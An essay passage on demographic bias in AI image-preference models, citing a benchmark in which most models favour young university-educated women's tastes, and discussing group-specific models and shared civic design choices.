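A model that ignores demographics can still match some groups' preferences better than others'. *AesBiasBench* (2025) compared the judgments of 19 AI models that can interpret images with the preferences of different groups of people. When given no information about the user, 17 of the models matched women's preferences more closely than men's. When they assessed photos, nearly all came closest to the preferences of university-educated women aged 22 to 25. This may partly reflect which groups had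 the most raters, since larger groups have steadier averages that are easier to match.

Developers can use demographic data to check which groups a model serves badly without using it to decide what each person sees. Such checks would also partly provide the more pluralistic evaluation called for in the LAION audit.

Separate models may also separate audiences, because people who see only what their group already likes have less chance to discover anything else. None of these studies followed users for long enough to measure this. A single default can hide pictures too. If everyone gets the sunset, members of group A see neither the landscape nor the street photo. A group model could include some pictures from other groups and let people switch to another group's model, much as Midjourney users can try each other's profile codes.

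Group models are least useful when people have to share the result. Montreal can give each resident a different picture of a new square, but it can build only one. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* asks what aligning a system to "the people" means when their preferences differ, and better predictions of each group's taste don't answer that. The city could choose the design with the highest average rating, the one most people vote for, or the one whose lowest group rating is highest. Mushkani and colleagues suggest using the generator to make several versions of a contested design, so that residents can discuss what each would gain or lose.
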